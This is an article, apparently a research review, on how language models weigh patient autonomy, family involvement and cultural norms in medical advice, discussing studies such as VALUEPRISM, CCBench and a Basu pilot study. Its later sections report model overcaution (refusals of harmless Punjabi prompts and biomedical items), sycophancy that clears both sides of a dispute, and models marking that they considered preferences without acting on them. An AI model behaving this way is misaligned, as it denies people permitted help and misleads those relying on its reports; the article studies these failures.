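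This consistency also shows a limit of the method. The model nearly always gives the same answer to a case, so its predicted chance of choosing the hold would be close to 0% or 100%, rather than 68%, if the four principles fully explained its choices. Something the tags don't record must be affecting many of its decisions.

The researchers also reworded the cases for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Repeating a case changed 3% of the answers, and rewording it changed fewer than 9%. Reversing a phrase that carried one of the values, for instance by making a patient prefer the other treatment, changed 23%. Chandak and colleagues take this as evidence that the models respond to values and not to wording. But more than three-quarters of the answers stayed the same after the reversal. Some of these may still have been appropriate, since other considerations in the case could favour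 the same option.

The table compares the pooled priorities of the 25 American physicians with those of six models.

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
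| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

To judge whether a model was unusual, the researchers measured how far its four shares were from the physicians' pooled shares, and compared this with how far individual physicians were from their colleagues. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range that covered 95% of the physicians. The other four, Sonar Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and GPT-5.2, all gave autonomy a small share.

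The result for the other eight covers all four principles together. On autonomy alone, the models look less like physicians. All 12 gave it a smaller share than the pooled physicians did, and six gave it a smaller share than any of the 25 individual physicians, whose lowest share was 16.7%.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than those in the two studies. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol. Autonomy's share was 12.0%, about double that for GPT-5.2 and just inside the physicians' range. Beneficence still had the largest share, at 68.7%. The model changed its usual recommendation in only 6 of the 50 cases. A hospital would need to repeat such a test with each new version.

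### How firm the VALUEPRISM figures are

The exact percentages depend on the tags, and physicians disagree about those. Eight physicians tagged all the cases again without seeing the original tags. Pairs of them agreed on 59% of the tags, and their tags matched the original ones 70% of the time. With the new tags, only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle. The ranking of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were still closest, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still furthest.

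A different statistical method also raised the physicians' share for autonomy from 43.7% to 55.8% and identified four more models, including Claude Opus 4.5, as probable outliers. So the finding that some models are far from these physicians is fairly solid, but the boundary between normal and unusual models is much less certain.

The first version of *What Does the AI Doctor Value?* had 20 physicians and three outliers. It described most models as having achieved "value calibration", and presented the sameness of each model's answers as a failure of pluralism. The latest version presents VALUEPRISM as a measuring instrument and limits the comparison to this panel of physicians. The added caution is justified because the physicians were unpaid American volunteers and the cases were all in English. Physicians in Chengdu or Riyadh might have given autonomy less weight, which would make the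 same models look more typical.

The models' explanations were more balanced than their choices. The researchers checked whether each explanation included the principles on both sides of the case. In the psychiatric case, an answer that included both principles in favour of the hold but only one of the two against it would score ½ × (2/2 + 1/2) = 0.75. The average score was 0.86. A measure of how much attention each principle received was lower, at 0.61, probably because the explanations included more support for the chosen option. A language model did the counting and sometimes tagged routine remarks as ethical ones, so the true coverage may be lower.

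Basu's pilot study found a similar gap between acknowledging a patient's values and acting on them, so a model's paragraph about autonomy doesn't prove that the patient's wishes affected its recommendation.

VALUEPRISM doesn't measure support for families either. Its cases set autonomy against the other three principles, never against a family's claim to decide. In one case, parents want intensive care to continue for their very premature baby while some clinicians think it has become disproportionate, but the parents are speaking for a patient who can't speak for herself. The physicians who reviewed the draft cases also rejected some because the patient's capacity or a surrogate's authority already settled the answer. They might well have rejected a case based on the son's request for the same reason, since his mother is competent.

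A low share for autonomy is therefore closer to medical paternalism than to family-determination. GPT-5.2 mostly recommended the option tagged as best for the patient's health. In response to the son's message, a model with that priority might tell his mother the truth because she needs treatment, or delay because the news could harm her. Nothing in GPT-5.2's VALUEPRISM profile suggests it would recognise her son's right to decide.

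### How both findings can hold

The model has a different role in each study. In Jeripity Venkata's study, users ask what to do about their own careers and marriages, so a model that supports the user will usually sound individualist. In VALUEPRISM, the model plays the doctor and has to weigh the patient's wishes against medical benefit and harm. The same model could tell a woman to keep her job despite her husband's wishes and still recommend treatment that a patient has refused.

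The studies also use different comparison groups. Jeripity Venkata meant to compare the models with the general public in ten countries, while Chandak and colleagues compared them with American doctors, who gave autonomy a lot of weight. Even with perfect data, a model could be both more individualist than the average Nigerian and less protective of autonomy than the average American doctor.

The two tests rank the three companies' models in opposite orders, which suggests that the tests measure different things. In the study of personal advice, GPT-5.4 had the largest individualist gap, followed by Claude and then Gemini. In VALUEPRISM, the Gemini model gave autonomy the largest share, followed by the Claude model and then the GPT model. If both tests measured a single preference for the individual, we would expect the orders to match. However, three companies are too few to establish a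 pattern, and the two studies used different versions of each model.

A model's reputation as "individualist" is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a hospital. The son is the user asking for help, and his mother is the patient. A model that tends to support the user could favour him, and one that puts medical benefit first could overlook what both of them want. Neither tendency would lead the model to ask his mother how much she wants to know.

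### Who the model thinks is deciding

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the role of the decision-maker matters. The study gave 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 208 cases, each with two options that served different principles. The models had to answer with a single letter. Some of the VALUEPRISM researchers worked on the study, which used a similar tagging method.

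All 11 models favoured justice above the other principles, choosing it in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was an option. They usually chose the version of justice that shares resources equally over the one that prioritises the sickest. But their answers varied with who was supposed to be deciding. Among OpenAI's GPT models, the odds of choosing the option tagged with autonomy were 5.71 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was, and 3.72 times as high when a medical team was.

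Odds 5.71 times as high raise the probability by a smaller factor. For example, if a model chose autonomy in 30% of the committee cases, it would choose it in about 71% of the individual cases. That is still a large difference, but the researchers sorted finished cases by the decision-maker each one mentioned, rather than changing only the decision-maker in the same case. Committees tend to handle scarce drugs and trial places, while individuals tend to handle their own treatment, so differences between the dilemmas probably explain part of the gap.

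If some of the effect is real, a doctor's wording could affect the model's advice. "What should the ethics committee do about this family's request?" might produce a different recommendation from "What should this patient decide?", even if the facts are the same. A hospital could easily check this by asking the model both questions about the same invented patient.

The rare-disease results also conflict with VALUEPRISM in one respect. When autonomy and beneficence were directly opposed, the models consistently favoured autonomy, whereas in VALUEPRISM, GPT-5.2 gave beneficence about 11 times the share it gave autonomy. The two studies differ in their cases, models and answer formats, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflict. The evidence does not support a general claim that models favour or neglect autonomy.

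### Consent questions that look like medical questions

*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models at the Mayo Clinic on 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, covering matters such as consent, confidentiality and refusal of treatment. Five physicians answered the same cases, and their majority answer served as the standard. ChatGPT 4o matched it on 27 cases, Llama 3.1 on 26 and Gemini 1.5 on 22.

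One example suggests why the models did so badly. A nine-year-old girl breaks her elbow at school and a teacher brings her to hospital. She needs surgery, but not urgently. When the researchers asked "Can the surgeon proceed with the surgery?", Gemini answered yes, because the operation was in her best interest. When they then asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", it answered no, because her parents had to agree. Gemini could evidently apply the consent rule, but had treated the first question as one about medical benefit rather than permission.

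After the team reworked its prompts, agreement rose to between 38 and 40 cases out of 44. This overstates the improvement, because the researchers adjusted the prompts on the same 44 cases they used to measure it, and continued until they could remove no more disagreements. The new wording of the girl's case also hints at the answer, which real users won't always do. The son, for instance, asks the assistant to send a result and describe an ulcer, and doesn't mention consent.

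Current models would probably do much better on these cases, but the example shows how a model can neglect a patient's or parent's authority without rejecting it in principle. A hospital could reduce the risk by instructing an assistant that drafts messages to check who has agreed to receive a result before drafting anything.

### American answers to Australian questions

A model can also refer to one country's institutions without adopting its ethics. *PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 small open models on Australian standards for psychologists and psychiatrists. Each model answered 2,612 open-ended questions, all with an instruction to respond "in the context of Australia". Nearly all the models still mentioned American institutions or services. One response directed a user to an American suicide hotline, which would be useless to someone in Australia.

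The models seldom confused Australia with anywhere else in this way, and the researchers report no similar mentions of Chinese or European services, although many of the models are built on Chinese models. The researchers suggest that American norms dominate the training data, which is also one way assumptions about consent could enter a model.

The finding provides little direct evidence about autonomy, because a model can recommend an American hotline and still respect the wishes of an Australian family. The models were also far smaller than the leading chatbots, with at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). But the study shows that naming a country in the instructions doesn't guarantee an answer that fits that country. A hospital in Sydney that told its assistant to follow Australian consent rules would still have to check its drafts.

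### How stable is a model's "culture"?

The cultural values measured in a model can depend more on the test's design than on the model. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 opinion-survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the words, did not change a question's meaning, but it often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

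Reversing the order of the answers might therefore change whether a model appears "American" or "Japanese" in such a survey. Khan and colleagues also found that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues didn't reliably predict its agreement on others. Even optimised instructions to adopt a culture's perspective produced erratic answers unlike those of real people.

Jeripity Venkata avoided part of this problem by asking for advice instead of survey answers, but used only one wording for each dilemma. Chandak and colleagues tested different wordings, and their results changed little. However, their cases offer only two options, and Khan and colleagues show that this can affect results. An earlier study had found that a model preferred saving lives in some countries over others, but the finding did not replicate once the model could say it was indifferent. A doctor who receives the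 message also has more than two options, including phoning the son's mother.

Most importantly, a model's answers on one issue are a poor guide to its answers on another, so we can't tell from its answers about arranged marriage or intensive care whether it will send a cancer diagnosis to a patient's son. To find out, a developer would have to send it messages like the son's, in several wordings and languages, with and without a named country, and sometimes from a daughter or a husband. The developer would also need to record both what the model recommends and what it does, because it could praise the patient's autonomy in its note to the doctor and still address the draft to her son.

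## Can a model tell what a particular patient wants?

A model that favoured neither patients nor families could still get the mother's case wrong, because it would lack information about which arrangement she prefers. Unless somebody asks her, the model can only infer her preference from what people of her background tend to want and what she has revealed in earlier messages. Background is a poor guide to any one patient's preference. The evidence on earlier messages is more limited, but it suggests models make little use of them.

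### How much her background reveals

In the survey by Blackhall and colleagues, 47% of elderly Korean Americans thought a patient should hear the diagnosis, so a model given only a patient's ethnicity would predict that patient's preference little better than chance. Adding the patient's language or years in the country ought to improve the prediction.

Matsumura, Bito and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Acculturation of Attitudes Toward End-of-Life Care* by giving a questionnaire to 539 English-speaking and 340 Japanese-speaking Japanese Americans in Los Angeles, and to 304 people in Nagoya, Japan. After adjusting for demographic differences and health, they found that the odds of wanting a terminally ill patient to be told were 8.85 times as high among the English speakers as in Nagoya, and 2.8 times as high among the Japanese speakers in Los Angeles. If 30% of people in Nagoya had wanted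 this, those ratios would correspond to about 79% of the English speakers and 55% of the Japanese speakers.

The preference for family involvement did not fade in the same way. Asked who should decide on a patient's behalf, 75% of the English speakers wanted a group, compared with 57% of the Japanese speakers in Los Angeles and 69% of people in Nagoya. *Acculturation and End-of-Life Decision Making* (Bito, Matsumura and colleagues, 2007) reports on 18 focus groups with 122 people from the same three populations. All three preferred to decide with their families, though they saw written directives differently. So fluent English would be some evidence that a woman of Japanese descent wants to hear her diagnosis, but no evidence that she wants her son kept out of later decisions.

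Matsumura and colleagues compared different people at one time, so they couldn't show that moving to Los Angeles had changed anyone's mind. Their figures are also more than twenty years old. A model that relied on them might apply an outdated stereotype of Japanese families. Jeripity Venkata suspected current models of doing this, but based that suspicion on the wrong survey questions.

*End-of-life care among Koreans in critical care and community-dwelling Korean Americans*, a review published in December 2025, similarly found that Korean Americans who were younger, spoke better English or had lived longer in the United States tended to prefer openness and autonomy. But many of the studies it covered recorded little about immigration history, and most treated older first-generation immigrants as one group.

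Even a careful measure of acculturation may predict little about what a patient wants. In *United States Acculturation and Cancer Patients' End-of-Life Care*, interviewers used a 19-item scale to assess how "Americanized" the family carers of 171 terminally ill cancer patients were. Patients whose carers scored higher were more likely to want information about their prognosis, but the odds ratio was only 1.31, with a confidence interval from 1.00 (no difference) to 1.72. A hospital's AI assistant would usually have much less information, perhaps only a surname and a language setting.

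### One person, two ways of deciding

The same person can also want different arrangements for different decisions. Alolod, Litsas and Siminoff (2025), in *Reconsidering autonomy*, interviewed 40 Asian Americans, mostly of Chinese, Filipino or Indian descent, about two imagined situations. In one, they were renewing a driving licence and had to decide whether to register as organ donors. In the other, a close relative who had never discussed donation was dying after an accident, and the hospital asked participants about donating the relative's organs. They thought aloud as they decided, then explained their reasons.

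The researchers called a decision individualistic if the person considered it theirs alone to make, and relational if the person took account of relatives' wishes, cultural norms or obligations to society. By this measure, 17 of the 40 (42.5%) decided relationally about their own registration, and 31 (77.5%) did so about a relative's organs. At least 14 people therefore changed approach within a single interview.

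One of them, an 18-year-old Korean American woman, said that registering was "my personal choice" and that nobody else had a say. But she would let her brother decide about a relative's organs, because she might be too emotional to think clearly and he would know what their parents wanted. A model given only her first answer could easily have left her brother out of the second decision.

The researchers found no statistically significant link between people's approach and their ethnicity, age, education or upbringing in the United States. That doesn't rule out such links, since a sample of 40 could reveal only large differences, and just three participants were Korean.

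The coding is also loose in places. The researchers counted one woman as relational because she would donate a relative's organs to give a stranger a better chance of life, although she mentioned nobody else's wishes. They counted another as individualistic when she refused out of respect for what her relative had wanted, which seems to fit their definition of relational better. People also naturally think about their family when the organs belong to a family member. The young woman's example matters more than the percentages, because her wishes don't contradict each other. Likewise, the mother might want to hear her diagnosis in private and still want her children to decide together about intensive care if she lost consciousness.

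### CCBench: clues in past conversations

A person's own words might reveal preferences that group averages don't show. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether language models can pick up people's cultural preferences from their earlier conversations and use them when answering health questions.

The team started with health profiles of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. The profiles come from Mosaica, a resource that cultural experts compile from interviews and work with the communities. With help from a Gemini model, the team extracted 13 to 20 norms for each culture and linked each norm to one or more values. For example, they linked the Afghan norm of deferring to a husband or father with family duty and religious adherence.

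They then created ten simulated people for each culture, 60 in all, randomly deciding whether each person held (+1) or rejected (−1) each value. A person's stance on a norm is the average of their scores for the values linked to it. An Afghan woman who holds both family duty and religious adherence scores +1 and follows the norm of deferring to her husband. If she rejects both, she scores −1 and avoids it. If she holds only one, she scores 0 and they leave that norm out of her test. Because people within each culture differ so much, a model can't do well by applying a stereotype.

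For each person, GPT-5.2 wrote 18 past conversations with an AI assistant. Fifteen began with opening lines from real chatbot users, and three with questions about health or daily life. Nobody names their culture. Some norms appear only in a person's manner, such as saying "yes" to mean "I'm listening", but people directly state their practices, such as deferring to elders.

Finally, each model answered 52 real questions from online health forums for each of the 60 people, or 3,120 person-question pairs in total. For each norm a person followed or avoided, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation on how the answer should take it into account, then judged whether the answer did so.

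The follow rate is the share of the norms people follow that the answers accommodate. The avoid rate is the share of the norms people reject where the answers are consistent with that rejection. For example, if a woman doesn't defer to her husband, an answer that treats the decision as hers would count towards the avoid rate.

With the past conversations available, GPT-5.2 had a follow rate of 0.065 and an avoid rate of 0.517. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

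score = 2 × 0.065 × 0.517 ÷ (0.065 + 0.517) ≈ 0.115

An ordinary average would be 0.291. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower rate, so a model that ignores the norms people follow can't score high by doing well on the norms they reject.

The table compares three conditions: the model received only the health question, it also received the past conversations, or its instructions stated the person's norms outright.

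| Model | Follow rate: question only | Follow rate: with conversations | Follow rate: norms stated | Avoid rate: question only | Avoid rate: with conversations | Avoid rate: norms stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.222 | 0.473 | 0.517 | 0.509 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.021 | 0.049 | 0.267 | 0.382 | 0.453 | 0.394 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.237 | 0.382 | 0.460 | 0.277 |
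| Llama 90B | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.145 | 0.397 | 0.379 | 0.255 |

A fifth model, Qwen-3.5, often produced no final answer when it had extra context, so its scores say little about culture.

The past conversations raised GPT-5.2's follow rate by only 3 percentage points and its avoid rate by about 4. Most of its avoid rate was there before the model had any information about the person, because an answer about a rash that doesn't mention a husband suits a woman who doesn't defer to hers. Varadarajan and colleagues recognise this and call it a Western default, but "generic" may be a better word, since a short answer about a rash would probably leave out family customs in any culture.

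They also report that models adapted less to people who followed more norms, and suggest that models treat strongly traditional people as outliers. The two rates alone would produce this pattern. At GPT-5.2's rates, someone who follows eight norms and rejects two would receive fitting answers on about 16% of those norms, compared with about 43% for someone who follows two and rejects eight.

Stating the norms in GPT-5.2's instructions raised its follow rate to 0.222 and its combined score to 0.309. Telling it to look for cultural clues in the conversations, step by step, raised its follow rate only to 0.103. Even with the norms stated, GPT-5.2 failed to accommodate nearly four out of five of the norms people followed.

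The other three models in the table became worse at respecting rejected norms when their instructions listed those norms. DeepSeek-R1's avoid rate fell from 0.460 to 0.277. This may be because naming a custom makes a model more likely to bring it up, even if the instructions say the person rejects it. If so, a note in the mother's record that she doesn't want her family to decide could make the assistant more likely to suggest consulting them. A hospital should test for this before relying on such notes.

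### What a low CCBench score means

The scores depend on GPT-5.2's grading, which didn't match people's especially well. Two human graders who checked 50 responses agreed with each other 74% of the time, while GPT-5.2 agreed with one 64% of the time and the other 62%. Varadarajan and colleagues consider this good enough, but agreement can look high just because most answers fail. In GPT-5.2's own results with the conversations, a grader who marked every norm as unmet would have agreed with the automated grader about 71% of the time.

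GPT-5.2 was one of the models tested, but it also wrote the conversations and recommendations and helped choose the questions. An error in its output about what a Nepali patient would want could therefore affect every stage.

A larger problem is that many of the norms seem irrelevant to the questions. GPT-5.2 was supposed to select questions relevant to more than 90% of the norms. But the Chinese list includes avoiding appointments on dates that contain a 4, eating warm food during illness and keeping the body intact after death. The average Chinese persona follows or avoids nearly 16 norms. An answer about acne that accounted for all of them would be long and rather strange, so some of the models' omissions were probably sensible.

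Other norms may not deserve simple accommodation. One Chinese norm is to put the family's wellbeing before one's own health, even sacrificing that health to care for others. Another is to stop taking prescribed medicine once the symptoms subside. A good doctor would want to know about both, and might help the patient find someone to share the caring or explain why she needs to keep taking the tablets. It would be a mistake to make it easier for her to neglect her health. Accommodating an Afghan norm of agreeing with a treatment plan out of politeness would mean gently checking whether the patient really agrees. CCBench gives these norms equal weight, and how well its recommendations handle them depends on what GPT-5.2 wrote.

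CCBench doesn't measure how often a model would respect a patient who had said that her daughter makes the decisions. All six cultures have a norm about families taking part in decisions, but the published results combine it with other norms. None of the norms is about relatives hearing a diagnosis before the patient, and the patient is always the person typing. The companies have also released newer models since. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that a model will use what a patient has told it unless someone checks.

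### When cultural details distract the model

Making models more sensitive to culture could also make them respond to cultural details that are irrelevant to the illness. In *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, Rezaei and Shakeri (2026) took 150 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and rewrote each in nine ways. They made the patient Indigenous Canadian, Middle Eastern Muslim or Southeast Asian by adding an identity, a setting or both. An identity might be "a 31-year-old Muslim man", and a setting might be that his symptoms began during evening prayer at a mosque. A tenth version added a neutral sentence about the patient arriving with a relative and showing identification. Including the originals, there were 1,650 questions, and a clinician confirmed that none of the additions changed the correct answer.

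When the models gave only an answer, including both the patient's identity and setting lowered the average accuracy of each of the five models by 3 to 7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 answered 139 of the original questions correctly, 136 with the neutral sentence, and 128 when the patient had both a Middle Eastern Muslim identity and a matching setting. On average, either detail alone lowered its accuracy no more than the neutral sentence did. When GPT-5.2 wrote a short explanation before answering, the average loss from both details together fell from 6.2 percentage points to 2.7.

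The combined version adds more text than the neutral sentence does, so part of the loss may come from the extra editing. Rezaei and Shakeri also report that more than half of the explanations that referred to culture ended in a wrong answer, but this finding is doubtful. For DeepSeek-R1 with both details, they count 210 wrong answers among such explanations, but its reported accuracy implies fewer than 60 wrong answers in total.

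The main result, the loss of accuracy, doesn't depend on that count. It shows that a model can become less accurate when it reacts to irrelevant details, which isn't quite the same as showing that deliberately adapting to a patient does harm. Still, one obvious way to adapt is to put a patient's cultural background into every prompt, and the study suggests that this could make some diagnoses worse. A hospital could reduce the risk by leaving the background out when the model helps with a diagnosis and adding it only when the model words a message. The prompt would still have to include anything that affects treatment. If a patient with diabetes fasts during Ramadan, for example, the prompt needs to include that before the model suggests when she should take her medicine.

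### When the patient states a preference

If the patient has stated her wishes plainly and the doctor passes them on, the model doesn't need to infer them. Basu's March 2026 pilot study tested whether a model's recommendation changes when it is given the patient's wishes. It used two cases based on notes about patients covered by Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

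Four models each received every case 13 times, once without any patient preference and once with each of 12 patient statements, for a total of 104 trials. The statements formed six opposing pairs. In one pair, the patient either cared more about quality than length of life or wanted to live as long as possible despite the side effects. In each trial, the model made a recommendation and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

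Basu measured sensitivity as the size of the change in that rating, divided by 4, the largest change the scale allows:

sensitivity = |rating with the preference − rating without it| ÷ 4

A change from 3 to 2, for example, gives 0.25. For eight of the statements, Basu also predicted whether the treatment should become more or less aggressive.

| Model | Average rating without a preference | Average sensitivity | Average change in points | Changes in the predicted direction |
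|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.274 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.177 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.156 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.130 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |

Basu describes these changes as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but the sensitivity scores correspond to 13% to 27%. Even those figures understate the models' responsiveness, because a rating can change by 4 points only if it starts at one end of the scale. Claude started at 2, so its rating could fall by 1 point or rise by 3. It fell by half a point on average for the patient who put quality of life first, which is half of the possible fall, and rose by 2 points for the patient who wanted to live as long as possible, which is two-thirds of the possible rise.

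The contrast between acknowledging a preference and acting on it is also weaker than it looks. The instructions told all four models to take stated preferences into account and to mark "true" or "false" for whether they had. All four marked "true" every time, but that is poor evidence that they had acknowledged the patient's values.

In the statement most relevant to consent, the patient asked to hear about every option, with its risks and benefits, and then make the decision herself. This statement didn't change GPT-5.2's rating in either case. Basu sensibly excluded it from the test of direction because it expresses no preference for milder or stronger treatment. A better measure would be whether the model offered her more options. The models had to report how many options they presented, but the published tables omit that number. None of the 12 statements was about the family, so the study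 doesn't show how a model would respond to "let my son decide".

Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond better to preferences, using only the heart case. Two of them each raised the number of changes in the predicted direction from four out of eight to five, a difference that could easily be chance. One had the model score each treatment against the patient's preferences, and the other had it disclose its own default leanings first. Making the model list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced its sensitivity.

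### Stereotyping her or ignoring her

The hospital's assistant could stereotype the mother by sending her result to her son because women of her age and background often prefer that. It could also ignore what she has written, for example by sending the pathology report straight to her phone after she had written several times that her son deals with her doctors.

As long as the assistant has to guess, reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. If it adapts on slight evidence, it will stereotype more patients, and if it waits for strong evidence, it will ignore more patients' wishes. A model that guessed better would make fewer errors of both kinds, but the trade-off would remain. Asking the patient first avoids much of this problem.

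Asking also makes sense when the assistant has a fairly good guess. Suppose her earlier messages make it 90% likely that she wants her son to hear first, and suppose telling him against her wishes would be 50 times as bad as troubling her with a question. If asking does 1 unit of harm, acting on the guess has an expected harm of 0.10 × 50 = 5. With these invented numbers, guessing is better only if the assistant is more than 98% sure, and none of these studies suggests that a model could justifiably be that sure about a family's private arrangements.

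Her earlier messages can still help a nurse decide what to ask. If she has mentioned that her son comes to her appointments, the nurse could ask whether she would like him there for the results. The Japanese American findings are a reason to ask separately who should hear the results and who should make decisions. The organ donation interviews are a reason to ask again when she faces a different kind of decision, even if her first answer was clear.

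The hospital then has to make sure her answer takes effect. In CCBench, models often failed to accommodate norms that their instructions stated outright, so it would be unwise to rely on a prompt such as "send results to her son." The records system could instead store the name of the person she chose and address the message, so that the model doesn't choose the recipient. For things that ordinary software can't enforce, such as how many treatments the model describes to her, staff could run the same case with and without her answer and compare the drafts.

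## Imposing one framework or trying to balance them all

Some patients won't have answered those questions when a result comes in, so the assistant also needs a policy for them. Applying one framework to them all risks marginalising people whose ethics differ from the default. They may get worse advice, or advice that is medically sound but doesn't fit the way they live. Trying to honour every framework risks paralysis, in which the assistant reaches no judgment of its own. It might refuse to advise, list the competing views without helping anyone choose, or agree with whoever is asking.

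Any default can marginalise somebody. Telling the patient first would fail Mrs. Kim, who was glad that her children had hidden her cancer from her, while going through the family would fail the many Korean Americans in the Los Angeles survey who thought the patient should know.

### Imported tools in Benin

*Algorithmic ethics and healthcare pluralism* (Maccaro, 2026) describes what happened when clinics in Benin received software designed for richer countries. The article draws on four field studies conducted between 2016 and 2024.

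Nurses assessing children for malaria had mobile apps that sorted cases by urgency. The nurses relied mainly on what the parents said, how the child seemed, earlier illnesses, recent travel and the season. The apps couldn't account for much of this, and the nurses often disregarded their recommendations. Ultrasound technicians with old or faulty machines asked colleagues, often through messaging apps, to help them read unclear images. Software meant to classify the images gave inconsistent or misleading results because connections were unstable and its training data came from other populations. The clinics eventually abandoned it. In rural maternity care, risk scores used only biomedical indicators, while community health workers also considered a woman's family, her access to transport and who could look after her.

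A risk score could be accurate about a woman's blood pressure and still lead to bad advice if she lives hours from a hospital and has nobody to drive her. A nurse in Houston would also want to know whether a patient had transport, so this problem isn't specific to one culture. Much of the difficulty in these cases comes from missing information and poor equipment, and a designer could fix some of it without settling any ethical disagreement.

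Maccaro argues that the tools also displace local practice. Standard thresholds override what clinicians know about their patients, imported categories replace local ideas of illness and urgency, and clinicians have to justify departing from the tool's output. In the three examples, however, local practice survived. The nurses overruled the app and the technicians kept asking their colleagues. The tools' poor fit is therefore well described, but displacement is mostly a fear. It is a reasonable one, because donors increasingly demand data-driven indicators, which may make the tools harder to ignore, and because a patient alone with a chatbot has no experienced colleague to consult.

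The article gives no counts or patient outcomes, so it can't show whether the nurses were right to overrule the app. Its cases don't concern who should hear a diagnosis, but its recommendations are still relevant to the son's message. Maccaro rejects both the idea that standards can apply unchanged everywhere and the relativist idea that nobody can judge practices across cultures. She recommends that software support people who know the local situation and that designers include those people's knowledge. On this view, the assistant would pass the son's request to a doctor who knows the family. That is sensible, but it leaves open what the doctor should do if the whole family wants the ulcer story.

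### Refusing to advise

Leading models rarely refuse outright, at least on ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) counted explicit refusals among 3,600 answers from each of four models in nine languages. GPT-4o declined 0.44% of the time, GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash never declined. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations, and only Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 refused any, ten and three respectively. Leading models also seem to refuse moral questions rarely. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) put direct moral questions to eight models, and recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast abstained at most 0.4% of the time. Gemma 2 9B, a small older model, abstained on 99% of one type of question.

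*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 8% to 99% of the items on five of eight biomedical tests. The refusals clustered in subjects such as basic science and inherited metabolic disease, so they seem to reflect caution about certain topics rather than doubt about ethics. Anthropic has since released newer versions.

The other exception concerns language. In *IndicSafe* (2026), an older Mistral model refused 62% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 refused far fewer. A model that refuses harmless prompts mainly in some languages marginalises the people who speak them, so the two risks can occur together.

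Referring someone to a professional is a milder and very common way to avoid a question. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested mental-health advice, and averaging its figures shows that models recommended a professional in about 95% of replies to patients and caregivers and 66% of replies to clinicians. A reply can both give useful advice and recommend a professional, and the son should talk to his mother's doctor. But a doctor who asks the hospital's assistant how to answer the son gains little from being sent to another doctor.

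### Listing views without helping

GPT-4o often failed to commit to an answer on a trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) posed the problem 1,000 times, and GPT-4o committed to neither option in 344 answers. Most of these discussed how complicated the ethics were and endorsed nothing, and most of the other noncommittal answers asked for more details.

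Newer models seem to have mostly stopped being this vague, since the ones Chandak and colleagues tested acknowledged both sides of a dilemma and still nearly always recommended one. But models can still be vague when users push back. *MedPRESS* (2026) had patients press models to accept unsafe medical beliefs, and judged 20% of the answers ambiguous, usually because they were noncommittal or didn't clearly reject the belief. The rate was 36% for Llama 3.3 70B but under 4% for GPT-5.4 Mini. A patient who gets a vague answer may take it as permission to carry on.

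*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found indirect wording in 87% of replies from eight models to personal questions, compared with 20% of human replies. The measure counts suggestions phrased more softly than commands, so "you might ask your mother what she wants to know" could count as indirect and still be good advice.

### Agreeing with whoever is asking

Researchers call this sycophancy, and the evidence for it is much stronger. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They gave each model every dispute from both sides, in separate conversations, and required it to judge whether the narrator had behaved badly. A model that clears both people has agreed with whoever was telling the story.

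They tested the consumer apps and the interface developers use to build products, which is how a hospital assistant would usually reach a model.

| Model | Cleared both sides: consumer app | Cleared both sides: developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

Tossing a coin for each verdict would clear both sides 25% of the time. Some of the verdicts that cleared both sides may be lenient rather than sycophantic, because the models could not answer that neither person was to blame. Even so, the gap between the columns means a hospital can't test the public chatbot and assume its own assistant will behave the same way.

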